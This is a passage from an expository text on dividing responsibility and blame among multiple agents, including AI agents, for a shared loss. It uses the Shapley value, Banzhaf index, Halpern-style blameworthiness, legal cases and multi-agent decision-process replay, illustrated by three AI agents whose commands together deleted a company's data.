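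Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, accept that there is no single measure of degrees of causality but deny that this matters. Nutrition researchers' diet scores are useful even though the researchers disagree about how to score a diet. A map of the influences on obesity, made for the British government, has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, so simply listing everything that contributed would not help anyone decide what to change. The three also reject Baron and colleagues' suggestion that people who give graded answers about causes are only reporting how sure they are. In one experiment, some participants were completely confident that a cause was weak.

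Illari and colleagues make the better case for keeping degrees as a tool, because an investigator with a hundred contributing factors has to rank them somehow. For a regulator or an insurer, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would accept the statement that one other sender had to hold back before the loss depended on B, and both would object to reading B's 1/2 as half of the guilt. Both sides also agree that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Demirtas illustrates why with ten teenagers who each push as hard as they can to move a boulder off a trapped climber. The strongest may have contributed most to the rescue, but she need not be more praiseworthy than the other nine.

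## How can one harm be divided so that the shares add up?

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility can't serve as shares of the $90,000 loss because they add up to more than the whole. Rescaling them would fix the sum, but it gives no reason to think the resulting shares are fair. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley started with a total that a group had produced together and showed that only one way of dividing it satisfies a few plausible conditions.

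### Averaging over every order

Shapley's method belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can bring about together. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) defines a cooperative game as a set of players, N, and a characteristic function, v. A coalition is any subset S of the players, and v assigns it a number, v(S). The empty coalition is always assigned 0.

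In economics, v(S) is usually a gain. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, instead define it as the damage that would have occurred if nobody outside S had acted wrongfully. The agents in S are called a coalition, but they need not have planned anything together or even known of each other. In the deletion example, v is $90,000 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for every other coalition.

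An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which v rises when the agent joins it. B adds $90,000 to a coalition that contains only A, but adds nothing to one that already contains A and C. Because the contribution depends on who has already joined, Shapley's method averages each agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could join. These orders are used only for the calculation and don't represent the order in which the agents acted.

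| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | $90,000 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | $90,000 |
| B, A, C | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The averages are the agents' Shapley values. A's share is 2/3, and B and C have 1/6 each.

Listing orders soon becomes tedious, and a formula gives the same result by going through coalitions instead. Agent i's Shapley value is the sum, over all coalitions S that contain i, of

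(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where n is the number of agents and s is the number in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which i joins just after the other members of S and before everyone else. With three agents, it is 1/3 for coalitions of one, 1/6 for coalitions of two and 1/3 for the coalition of all three. A makes a difference to {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, so its share is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. B makes a difference only to {A, B}, so its share is 1/6.

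The formula also shows how the Shapley value relates to the legal tests. The but-for test uses only an agent's marginal contribution to the full group, which is zero for B and C. The NESS test is met if there is some coalition to which the agent contributes the entire harm. According to *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, the Shapley value is based on the same contributions as the NESS test but averages them.

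Ferey and Dehez reach the same three shares in a pollution case. Three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where 75 units kill the fish. One firm pours 50 units and the other two pour 30 each, so the large firm's chemicals kill the fish only when combined with those of at least one small firm, just as A's grant of access needed a command from B or C. The large firm pays two thirds of the damage. Under the but-for test it would pay for everything, which Ferey and Dehez consider hardly fair.

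### Why the conditions allow only one answer

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Each has a meaning for blame or compensation:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm. The victim recovers the full loss and no more.
- Symmetry: two agents who make the same difference to every coalition get the same share. B and C must therefore pay equally.
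- Null player: an agent who makes no difference to any coalition pays nothing. Someone who was speeding on a distant highway does not pay for a car that others pushed off a mountain.
- Additivity: if a case combines two separate harms, each agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

Ferey and Dehez find additivity the hardest to interpret in law, but defend it with a case about two fish farms on one lake. A and B together destroy one farm, and B and C together destroy the other. If the losses are $60,000 and $40,000, A pays $30,000, C pays $20,000 and B pays $50,000. Additivity guarantees that these amounts are the same whether one court hears both claims or two courts hear one each.

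Splitting the deletion example into simpler games shows how the axioms force a single answer. Each piece is what the economist John Harsanyi called a coalition's dividend, the part of the coalition's harm that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for. No agent could have deleted the data alone, so each single agent has a dividend of 0. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} each have a dividend of $90,000. These add up to $180,000, twice the actual loss, so the trio {A, B, C} has a dividend of −$90,000 to correct the double counting.

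Within each piece, the members are interchangeable and everyone else is a null player, so symmetry, efficiency and the null-player axiom require an equal split among the members. Additivity then makes each player's total the sum of their shares in the pieces. A gets $45,000 + $45,000 − $30,000 = $60,000, while B and C each get $45,000 − $30,000 = $15,000.

In 1985 H. Peyton Young derived the same rule from three axioms instead of four. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two with strong monotonicity. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) states this condition for blame. If an agent contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its own blame must be at least as great in the first situation.

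An agent's share can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions. The null-player axiom also follows, because an agent whose marginal contributions are all zero must get the same share as an agent in a case with no harm, where efficiency and symmetry give everyone zero.

Strong monotonicity is more demanding than it looks, because it doesn't let the shares change unless marginal contributions do. Suppose it turns out that B deleted the data out of malice, while A and C made honest mistakes. Many people would want B to pay more and A less. But B's malice doesn't change anyone's marginal contributions, so all three shares must stay the same.

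### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index counts coalitions instead of orders. An agent's index is the proportion of coalitions of the other agents that the agent would turn from harmless to harmful by joining. A can join four coalitions: the empty one, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. It would make all but the empty one harmful, so its index is 3/4. B and C each make the difference only by joining {A}, so each has an index of 1/4.

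These numbers add up to 5/4, so charging each agent that fraction of the loss would collect $112,500 for a $90,000 loss. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) warn in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that the Banzhaf index can over-blame agents in this way. It can also under-blame them. If the loss had required all three agents, each would have an index of 1/4, and the company would recover only $67,500.

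Dividing each index by the total gives Braham and van Hees's degrees from the previous section, 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but it breaks additivity. Suppose one $60,000 loss required both A and B, and another $60,000 loss required A, B and C. If two courts each divide one loss this way, C pays nothing for the first and $20,000 for the second. If one court combines the losses, C pays only about $17,100, and A and B pay the difference. C therefore has a reason to argue for a single hearing. Under the Shapley value, C pays $20,000 either way.

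### Successive wrongdoers

In all these examples, the loss either happens in full or not at all. Often, though, one person injures somebody and another then makes the injury worse. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the Shapley value to such sequences.

Suppose the first wrongdoer does 60 of damage and the second adds 40 that could not have happened without the first. Then v(1) = 60, v(2) = 0 and v(1, 2) = 100. If the first wrongdoer joins first, the first adds 60 and the second adds 40. If the second joins first, the second adds nothing and the first adds 100. Averaging over the two orders gives shares of 80 for the first and 20 for the second. The first wrongdoer pays for the initial damage and half of the aggravation, because both wrongdoers were needed for the aggravation.

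With more wrongdoers, everyone up to that point in the sequence splits each new piece of damage equally. If a third person added another 30, each of the three would pay 10 of it, and the bills would be 90, 30 and 10. Ferey and Dehez prove that for such sequences only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency and two further conditions: a person's share must not depend on how much damage earlier wrongdoers did, and someone who adds no damage directly must pay the same as the next person in the sequence.

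They compare their rule with *Webb v Barclays Bank Plc and Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust* (2001), an English appeal case. Mrs Webb, who had had polio as a child, fell on a badly maintained forecourt at the bank where she worked. Doctors then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The court attributed £53,945 of this to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It charged the bank for all of the first amount and 25 per cent of the second.

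The bank's part therefore came to £81,947 and the hospital's to £84,006. The ordinary Shapley value would have split the cost of the amputation equally, leaving the bank with £109,949 and the hospital with £56,004. To fit the judgment, Ferey and Dehez use a weighted Shapley value, which drops symmetry so that a court can give one wrongdoer a larger part of the shared damage. The court gave the bank a weight of 25 per cent and the hospital 75 per cent because it thought the doctors were much more responsible for the amputation than the bank.

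The Restatement of Torts recommends the same two steps. A jury first divides the damage by causation as far as it can, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part it cannot divide further. Malice or gross carelessness can therefore affect the shares through the weights, which the mathematics does not determine.

This flexibility makes the agreement with case law less impressive. Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if every group of wrongdoers pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage its participation added. Game theorists call the set of such divisions the core. In a sequence of injuries, every division in the core matches some set of weights. In an American case, a ship's crew negligently started a fire, and the dock's operator sent the ship away before the fire was out. The court charged the operator for all the further damage.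 The Restatement's reporters criticised this because the further damage would not have happened without the original fire, yet this division also matches a set of weights. The cases therefore show that courts tend to respect the two limits, but they don't show that courts reason as Shapley did.

In the deletion example, the only unobjectionable division under these limits charges A the full $90,000, which is the but-for result that Ferey and Dehez reject in their pollution case. B's participation added nothing to the loss, since C would have deleted the data anyway, so B may pay at most $0, and the same is true of C. Ferey and Dehez also point out that no unobjectionable division exists when two fires each suffice to destroy a house. The Shapley value still splits that loss equally, but each person then pays more than their fire added.

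### What would the absent agents have done?

All these calculations start from a characteristic function, which someone has to choose. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that the Shapley value of an "appropriately defined" game is the best way for cartel members to split the compensation they owe. Much of the potential disagreement is about how to define that game appropriately.

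The value of v({B, C}) in the deletion example depends on what would have happened without A. So far, the assumption has been that access would be refused. But A might be a filter on a system that is open by default, in which case the data would have been lost without A too. Similarly, the company might have a standby agent that sends the delete command whenever B or C fails to. The table gives the Shapley values under each assumption.

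| What happens when an agent is absent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access without A; no command from an absent B or C | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Access stays open without A; no command from an absent B or C | 0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| No access without A; a standby sends any missing command | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |

The three agents did the same things in each row, but A's share of the loss ranges from none to all of it, depending on events that never took place.

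Ferey and Dehez answer this for legal cases by calculating v(S) as if the agents outside S had not acted wrongfully. The calculation then depends on what those agents had a duty to do, rather than on what would have happened in their absence. If a careful access controller would have refused the request, the first row applies. If a careful controller would also have granted it, A did nothing wrong and the second row applies. But a court has to decide what each agent ought to have done before it can calculate anyone's contribution, so it cannot use the Shapley value to make that decision.

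Triantafyllou and colleagues define the game differently, valuing a coalition by how much better the outcome would have been if its members had acted as well as possible while everyone else acted as they actually did. In the deletion example, A could have saved the data alone, and B and C could have saved it together. The shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because reversing each order turns one calculation into the other. For example, B's arrival completes the loss in the order A, B, C, and correcting B's action saves the data when the actions are corrected in the order C, B, A.

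The two definitions give different shares when an agent could have done more than hold back. Suppose B could have warned A that the request was a mistake, and A would have listened, while C had no way to warn anyone. Either A or B alone could have saved the data, and C's help would have made no difference. Under the definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues use, A and B each bear $45,000 and C bears nothing, although B and C sent the same command. If v instead records only the harm that would have occurred without the outsiders' actions, B's possible warning does not change the shares, and C still pays $15,000.

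### A late command and an extra copy

In the timed variant, the data would still have been lost without B, so v({A, C}) is still $90,000, and the other coalitions' values are also unchanged. A game built only from the final outcome therefore assigns C a $15,000 share for a command that arrived too late to have any effect.

One could first identify the actual causes and divide the loss only among them. C would then pay nothing, but the shares of A and B depend on how the analyst removes C. If the analyst leaves out C's command, the loss requires both A and B, and each pays $45,000. If the analyst treats C's command as a background fact, A's grant is enough to produce the loss, because C would have deleted the data if B had not. A would then pay $90,000, and B would pay nothing, even though B's command erased the data.

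The Halpern–Pearl definition suggests a reason to prefer the equal split. The 2015 version holds EC at 0 to show that B was a cause. If the analyst builds the game the same way, C becomes a null player, and A and B owe $45,000 each. The analyst still has to know which command arrived first and put that fact into the game. Ferey and Dehez mention preemption only as a possible extension of their model for successive injuries.

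Adding the second copy of B from the previous section, which also sends a delete command, changes the shares too. With four agents, A adds the whole loss unless it joins first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its share is 3/4. The three senders divide the remaining quarter equally, so each gets 1/12.

| | A | B | C | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | $60,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | – |
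| With the copy | $67,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |

B's operator still pays $15,000 in total for B and its copy. C's bill has halved and A pays the difference, though neither did anything differently. The operator would pay less if it ran more copies of the faulty agent. With ten copies of B, it would pay about $6,800 for all ten, C would pay about $700, and A would pay $82,500.

Treating all of one operator's copies as a single player restores the original shares. This makes sense when dividing a bill, because the operator pays for all the copies anyway. It doesn't help if ten companies each run their own copy of the same model, since they have no common operator to charge.

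Splitting A's job between two agents has a similar effect. If two access controllers both had to approve the request, and both did, each would pay $37,500. Together they would pay $75,000 instead of A's $60,000, and B and C would pay $7,500 each. So if a company adds a second approval step for safety and both approvers miss the problem, the agents that send bad commands pay less.

### When there are too many coalitions to check

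With n agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one. Three agents have 8 coalitions, 20 have 1,048,576 and 40 have about 1.1 trillion. Patterns in the game sometimes provide a shortcut, as with A and its interchangeable senders. Otherwise, an exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, and each value may require a simulation of the incident.

The usual solution is to draw random orders of the agents, record how much each agent adds to the loss in each order, and average each agent's contributions. For 20 agents, 1,000 random orders require at most 20,000 coalition values. The estimated shares still add up to the full loss because the contributions in each order do.

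The individual shares are uncertain, however. When the harm either happens in full or not at all, an agent with true share p adds the whole harm in a proportion p of all orders. The standard error of its estimated share after m random orders is √(p(1 − p)/m). With 1,000 orders in the deletion example, the standard error is about $1,340 for A and $1,060 for B. In about 95 per cent of such samples, A's bill would be within $2,600 of the correct $60,000 and B's within $2,100 of the correct $15,000. Reducing the error to a tenth requires a hundred times as many orders.

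Sampling is least reliable for agents with small shares. If A grants access to ten senders, each sender's true share is 1/110, or about $818. With only 100 random orders, a given sender has a 40 per cent chance of never adding the loss and so getting a bill of zero. Identical agents also usually get different bills from the same sample, which violates symmetry. An analyst who knows they are identical can fix this by averaging their estimates.

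Sampling more orders cannot correct mistakes in the characteristic function. If the analyst is wrong about what would happen without A, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share. If the agents are AI systems that may act differently each time, each coalition's value is itself an average over many runs, which adds another source of error.

### Must a group's responsibility be divisible?

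Efficiency seems the most harmless of the axioms for dividing payment, but it is more open to dispute for dividing blame. The philosopher D. E. Cooper's *Collective Responsibility* (1968) is about responsibility in the sense connected with blame, praise and punishment, not merely having caused something. Friedenberg and Halpern describe his comparison with a stew, in which no ingredient contributes a definite amount of the flavour because the flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine. Cooper argued that a group may likewise be to blame for something even though no part of that blame belongs to any particular member. Friedenberg and Halpern conclude that he would reject efficiency in such cases.

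Harsanyi's dividends show how the Shapley value arrives at shares that Cooper thought did not exist. In the deletion example, every nonzero dividend belongs to a pair or to the trio, so the whole loss comes from combinations of agents. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally because the characteristic function gives no reason to favour one member over another. This equal split follows from the symmetry axiom and does not measure how much of the loss each member produced, so it does not refute Cooper. With successive wrongdoers, Cooper's point applies only to the 40 of the damage that came from the combination, because the first wrongdoer caused the other 60 alone.

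This hardly matters to the company that lost its data. It needs $90,000, and splitting a joint loss equally is reasonable when nothing distinguishes the people who have to pay. Cooper's objection is harder to dismiss if someone tells B that it deserves a sixth of the blame, because that number comes from a rule for sharing and doesn't correspond to anything B did or knew. Friedenberg and Halpern keep efficiency but divide the group's blameworthiness instead of the harm. That blameworthiness depends on what the agents could have expected and how hard it would have been for them to coordinate.

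## What do knowledge, cost and the ability to coordinate add?

Unlike the Shapley value, the degree of blame, a second measure from Chockler and Halpern, takes account of what an agent believed before acting. The agent may be unsure of the facts, such as whether another agent will also send a command, or of how the system works, such as whether there is a backup. The analyst lists the situations the agent considers possible, each consisting of a causal model and a context, and the probability the agent gives to each. The degree of blame is then the action's expected degree of responsibility:

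blame = sum over situations of Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

In the firing squad of ten with one loaded rifle, the marksman who holds that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. But a marksman who is wrongly certain he has a blank has a degree of blame of 0, even though he killed the prisoner.

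In the deletion example, suppose C is sure that A has granted access and thinks that B will send its command with probability p. C's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if B sends the command and 1 if B does not, so C's blame is p/2 + (1 − p) = 1 − p/2. At p = 0.9 it is 0.55, and it never falls below 1/2, even if C is certain that B will act.

### The difference an agent expected to make

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much less likely the agent believed it could have made the harm. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a harm φ, the difference is

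δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)).

C expects the loss with probability 1 if it sends its command, and with probability p if it holds back, since B may still act. The difference is 1 − p. At p = 0.9 this is only 0.1, less than a fifth of C's degree of blame, because degree of blame gives C half responsibility for a loss that B would have caused anyway, while blameworthiness gives it none.

The measure also allows for what the alternative would have cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ may be 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. The full formula multiplies δ by a discount:

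blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less cost counts. An agent's blameworthiness is its highest score against any alternative, so it depends on everything the agent could have done. Suppose C could have stopped its other work to warn A, at a cost of $400, and was sure that A would then have blocked both commands. With N = $1,000, C's blameworthiness rises from 0.1 to 1 × 600/1,000 = 0.6. With N = $10,000, it is 0.96. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let whoever is judging the case choose N.

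### When the harm seems certain anyway

If C is certain that B will act and can only send its command or hold back, its blameworthiness is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result in a well-known example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones had been certain of this, he would not be blameworthy for the death, even though he intended it. They find this reasonable, partly because nobody can really be certain of this, and any doubt makes blameworthiness positive. They also treat blameworthiness as only one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

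Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, rejects the result that nobody in a firing squad is responsible for the death if every member is certain that the others will shoot. An earlier definition by Braham and van Hees avoids this result because it depends on whether the agent could have lowered the chance that its own action would cause the harm. But that definition can clear an agent who should be held responsible. In one of Beckers's examples, an assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. The assassin flips a second switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, flipping it also lowers the chance that his own choice will be a cause of the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4.

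Beckers therefore puts the two tests in order. An agent is responsible for a harm if its action caused the harm, by his Counterfactual NESS definition, and it believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

- made the harm less likely, or
- left the harm equally likely but made it less likely that the agent would cause it.

His degree of responsibility is the first difference plus the second multiplied by a weight, α. In the deletion example, C could have reduced the chance of the loss by 1 − p, and the chance of causing it from 1 to 0, so C's degree is 1 − p + α. The table compares the three measures with p = 0.9 and α = 0.5, using Chockler and Halpern's original degree of responsibility. In the timed variant, B and C each expect the other to act with probability 0.9 and know that B's command would arrive first.

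| | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness at zero cost | Beckers's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, deletion example | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B, timed variant | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C, timed variant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Blameworthiness is the same for B, whose command erased the data, and C, whose command arrived too late, because it depends only on what each expected. Beckers's degree of responsibility differs between them because it requires the action to have been a cause. But Beckers gives no value for α, and in the deletion example C's degree equals α when C is certain that B will act. The degree can also exceed 1, and is 1.5 if C is sure that B will not act.

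AI agents can reach this kind of certainty more easily than people can. If B and C are copies of the same model and know they have read the same misleading ticket, each can be almost sure that the other will do what it does. Their blameworthiness is then close to zero, although neither has a better excuse than a single agent would have.

### A hundred fishermen

Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who live by a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each thinks it very likely that ten others will, so they all overfish and the fish die out. One fisherman's choice changes the outcome only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. Even if he thinks each of them has an independent chance of only 1 in 5 of overfishing, the probability of exactly nine doing so, and therefore his blameworthiness before any discount for cost, is about 0.0017.

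The fishermen's predictions came true, so nobody can say that they should have known better. As a group, though, they could have saved the fish and are plainly to blame. Degree of blame does not fall as far, because a fisherman who was certain that all the others would overfish would have a degree of 1/91. But it still does not depend on whether the fishermen could have agreed on a limit.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore apply the blameworthiness formula to groups. They compare the probability of the harm as things stood with its probability after some feasible attempt to coordinate, such as fining anyone who overfishes, rather than comparing two actions. The cost in the formula covers the group's attempt and the actions that follow from it. A group's blameworthiness is its highest score over all such attempts. The score is close to 1 if the fishermen could easily agree on fines that would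 work, but if no two of them speak the same language, coordinating may cost so much that the score is close to zero.

Modelling every conversation and bargain would be impractical, so the analyst assigns a cost directly to each set of probabilities that a group could bring about. The Shapley value then divides the whole group's blameworthiness among its members. If the fishermen are fully blameworthy as a group and all alike, each gets 1/100 of the blameworthiness.

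The deletion example shows how much the difficulty of coordinating can matter. Suppose all three agents were sure that everyone would act, and none would lose anything by holding back. B and C could have saved the data only by agreeing to hold back together.

| Cost of an agreement between B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Half of N | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Agreement impossible | 1 | 0 | 0 |

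The whole group's blameworthiness is 1 in every row, because A could always have refused access. As agreement becomes harder to reach, B and C bear less of the blame and A bears more, although A's options don't change. The companies that run B and C could therefore reduce their agents' blame by giving them no way to communicate. To prevent this, someone would have to decide what ways to communicate the agents should have had.

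### Seven committee members

Friedenberg and Halpern give a larger example, in which a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven. Everyone thinks the bill should pass, but five members vote no for outside reasons, such as their constituents' opinions, so it fails. Before the vote, the first member believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's probability of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

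Under these beliefs, the group's best plan was for all seven to apply pressure while she still voted no. This would have raised each of the other six members' chance of voting yes to 95 per cent, and the bill's chance of passing from 0.544 to 0.998, at a cost of 700. The published figures match N = 5,000, which gives a discount of 4,300/5,000 = 0.86. The group's blameworthiness is therefore 0.453 × 0.86 = 0.390, and the first member's share of it is 0.073.

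Five other members differ from her in one respect each.

| Member | Difference from the first member | Whole group | This member |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | Pressure adds 3n points instead of 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fourth | Pressure costs 150n instead of 100n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| Fifth | The others' chance of voting yes is 40 per cent | 0.560 | 0.125 |
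| Sixth | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The third member's blame is higher than the first's, although the group's is lower. Because she thought pressure would work less well, the group would have been less able to pass the bill, but her own vote mattered more. The second member's lower cost doesn't affect the group's blame, since the best plan for all seven didn't require her to change her vote. It raises her own share of the blame because some smaller groups would have needed her vote. Even the sixth member, who voted for the bill, bears some blame because she could have put pressure on the others.

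Each row uses a different member's beliefs and costs, so the figures in the last column are not shares of a single total. The six figures add up to 0.487, which is more than the whole group's blameworthiness in every row but one. Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the group's total only if the same beliefs and costs are used for every member.

### Whose beliefs should count?

The formulas accept any set of probabilities, so someone has to choose which to use. Suppose a driver who has had several beers thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian, or a doctor prescribes a drug without ever having read its warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge both by what they should have believed, rather than by what they did believe. Chockler and Halpern add a third possibility, what the agent believes after the event, and note that different legal theories have treated each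 of the three as relevant to responsibility.

Judging an agent by the beliefs it ought to have had, rather than by its own beliefs, can reverse a verdict. Suppose C thought B would act with probability 0.9, but would have estimated 0.1 if it had checked a log it was supposed to check. C's blameworthiness is 0.1 by its own beliefs and 0.9 by the beliefs it ought to have had. Suppose also that A, which has the largest Shapley share, thought that only one request in a hundred would lead to a harmful command. Its blame and blameworthiness are then both 0.01, but both could be close to 1 if it ought to have noticed the misleading ticket.

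Judging agents only by their actual beliefs would reward ignorance, and even cynicism about other agents. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop companies from escaping responsibility through poor documentation or inadequate safety checks. It defines a company's share of responsibility as proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, provided that a reasonably informed actor in its role would have foreseen the harm. Otherwise, the company's share is zero. Responsibility that no company bears goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring.

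Like the but-for test, this definition assigns no responsibility for duplicate causes. If different companies run B and C, neither is responsible, however foreseeable the loss was. The company that runs A bears all the responsibility if it could have foreseen the loss; otherwise, the institutions do.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply a standard of expected belief to AI systems that pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Suppose the system makes a mistake without asking for review, and the reviewer would have made the same mistake. Qi et al. still hold both the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, because they think the AI should always allow for the possibility that a human could help. If the AI does ask and the reviewer makes the mistake, they hold the reviewer responsible.

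An analyst can also leave out beliefs and measure only ability. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* does this for two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Their Shapley shares are 0.64 and 0.24, so the car that was better able to stop bears more responsibility. The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both had braked. But the shares would be the same even if the first car had good reason to believe that its brakes had failed.

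### Inferring what an AI agent believed

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. They recommend the objective standards that courts already know, because if liability depended on intention, people might escape it by using AI. An investigator who still wants to use an agent's actual beliefs has the practical problem of finding p.

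The simplest way to find out a model's degree of belief is to ask it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a single number, taken as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 differently worded questions about the same case. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models, a belief inferred from some answers ranked the others correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. The probabilities these models stated matched that belief fairly well.

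Stated probabilities still leave out some of the information a model has. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Adding the decision to the stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis, though not by much for the strongest models. If the probability had captured all the information the model had, the decision would not have improved them. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a related gap in simple grid worlds, where models often represented relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflected it.

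If C states that p is 0.9 but its decisions fit a p of 0.5, its blameworthiness could be 0.1 or 0.5, depending on which p is used. When C is asked also matters, because Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons. An investigator should therefore restart C from its saved reasoning at the point just before it sent the command, since a fresh copy of the same model might give a different p.

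## What changes when agents act in sequence and react to one another?

In the deletion example, B and C act without observing each other, so an analyst can remove B's command and leave C's unchanged. But many agents react to what others have done. Suppose B sends its command and C checks the storage a minute later, ready to delete the data if they are still there. C finds them gone and does nothing. An analyst who removes B's command but keeps C's inaction will wrongly conclude that the data would have survived, because C would have found the data and deleted them.

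An extra equation for C fixes this case, but in a long sequence of actions, each one can change everything that follows. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. An AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. If the treatment fails, a different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was better medicine, or only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. A model with a single round of choices cannot separate these explanations once the AI and the clinician have each acted several times.

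### Replaying a recorded run

Researchers usually describe such situations as a multi-agent Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward at each step. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the partially observable version, agents see only part of the state, and an agent's policy depends on its information state, which is whatever it has seen and remembered that is relevant to its choice.

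These probabilities say what tends to happen, not what would have happened in one particular run. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore rewrite the process as a structural causal model. Each state becomes a function of the previous state, the previous actions and a noise variable. Each action becomes a function of the agent's information state and another noise variable. The noise variables contain all the chance in the run, so once they have values, the equations produce exactly one sequence of events. An analyst can then replay a recorded run in three steps:

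1. Work out which noise values could have produced the record.
2. Set one action to an alternative.
3. Recompute everything that follows with the same noise, letting the agents respond as their policies dictate.

Many noise values usually fit the same record, so the analyst draws a sample of them, replays the run with each and averages the results.

### Why the replay has more than one answer

Suppose C deletes the data with probability 0.5 if B says nothing and 0.2 if B warns it. In the recorded run, B said nothing and C deleted the data. Would a warning have prevented the deletion?

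In one model, C draws a random number between 0 and 1. Without a warning, it deletes the data if the number is below 0.5. With a warning, it deletes the data if the number is below 0.2. C deleted the data without a warning, so its number must have been below 0.5. Two fifths of the numbers below 0.5 are also below 0.2, so a warning would have saved the data with probability 0.6. In another model, C deletes the data after a warning if the number is above 0.8. Since C's number was below 0.5, a warning would certainly have saved the data.

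B's silence matters more in one model than in the other. But both models give the same probabilities with and without a warning, so we can't tell them apart from logs, however many we have, or from experiments in which someone warns C at random.

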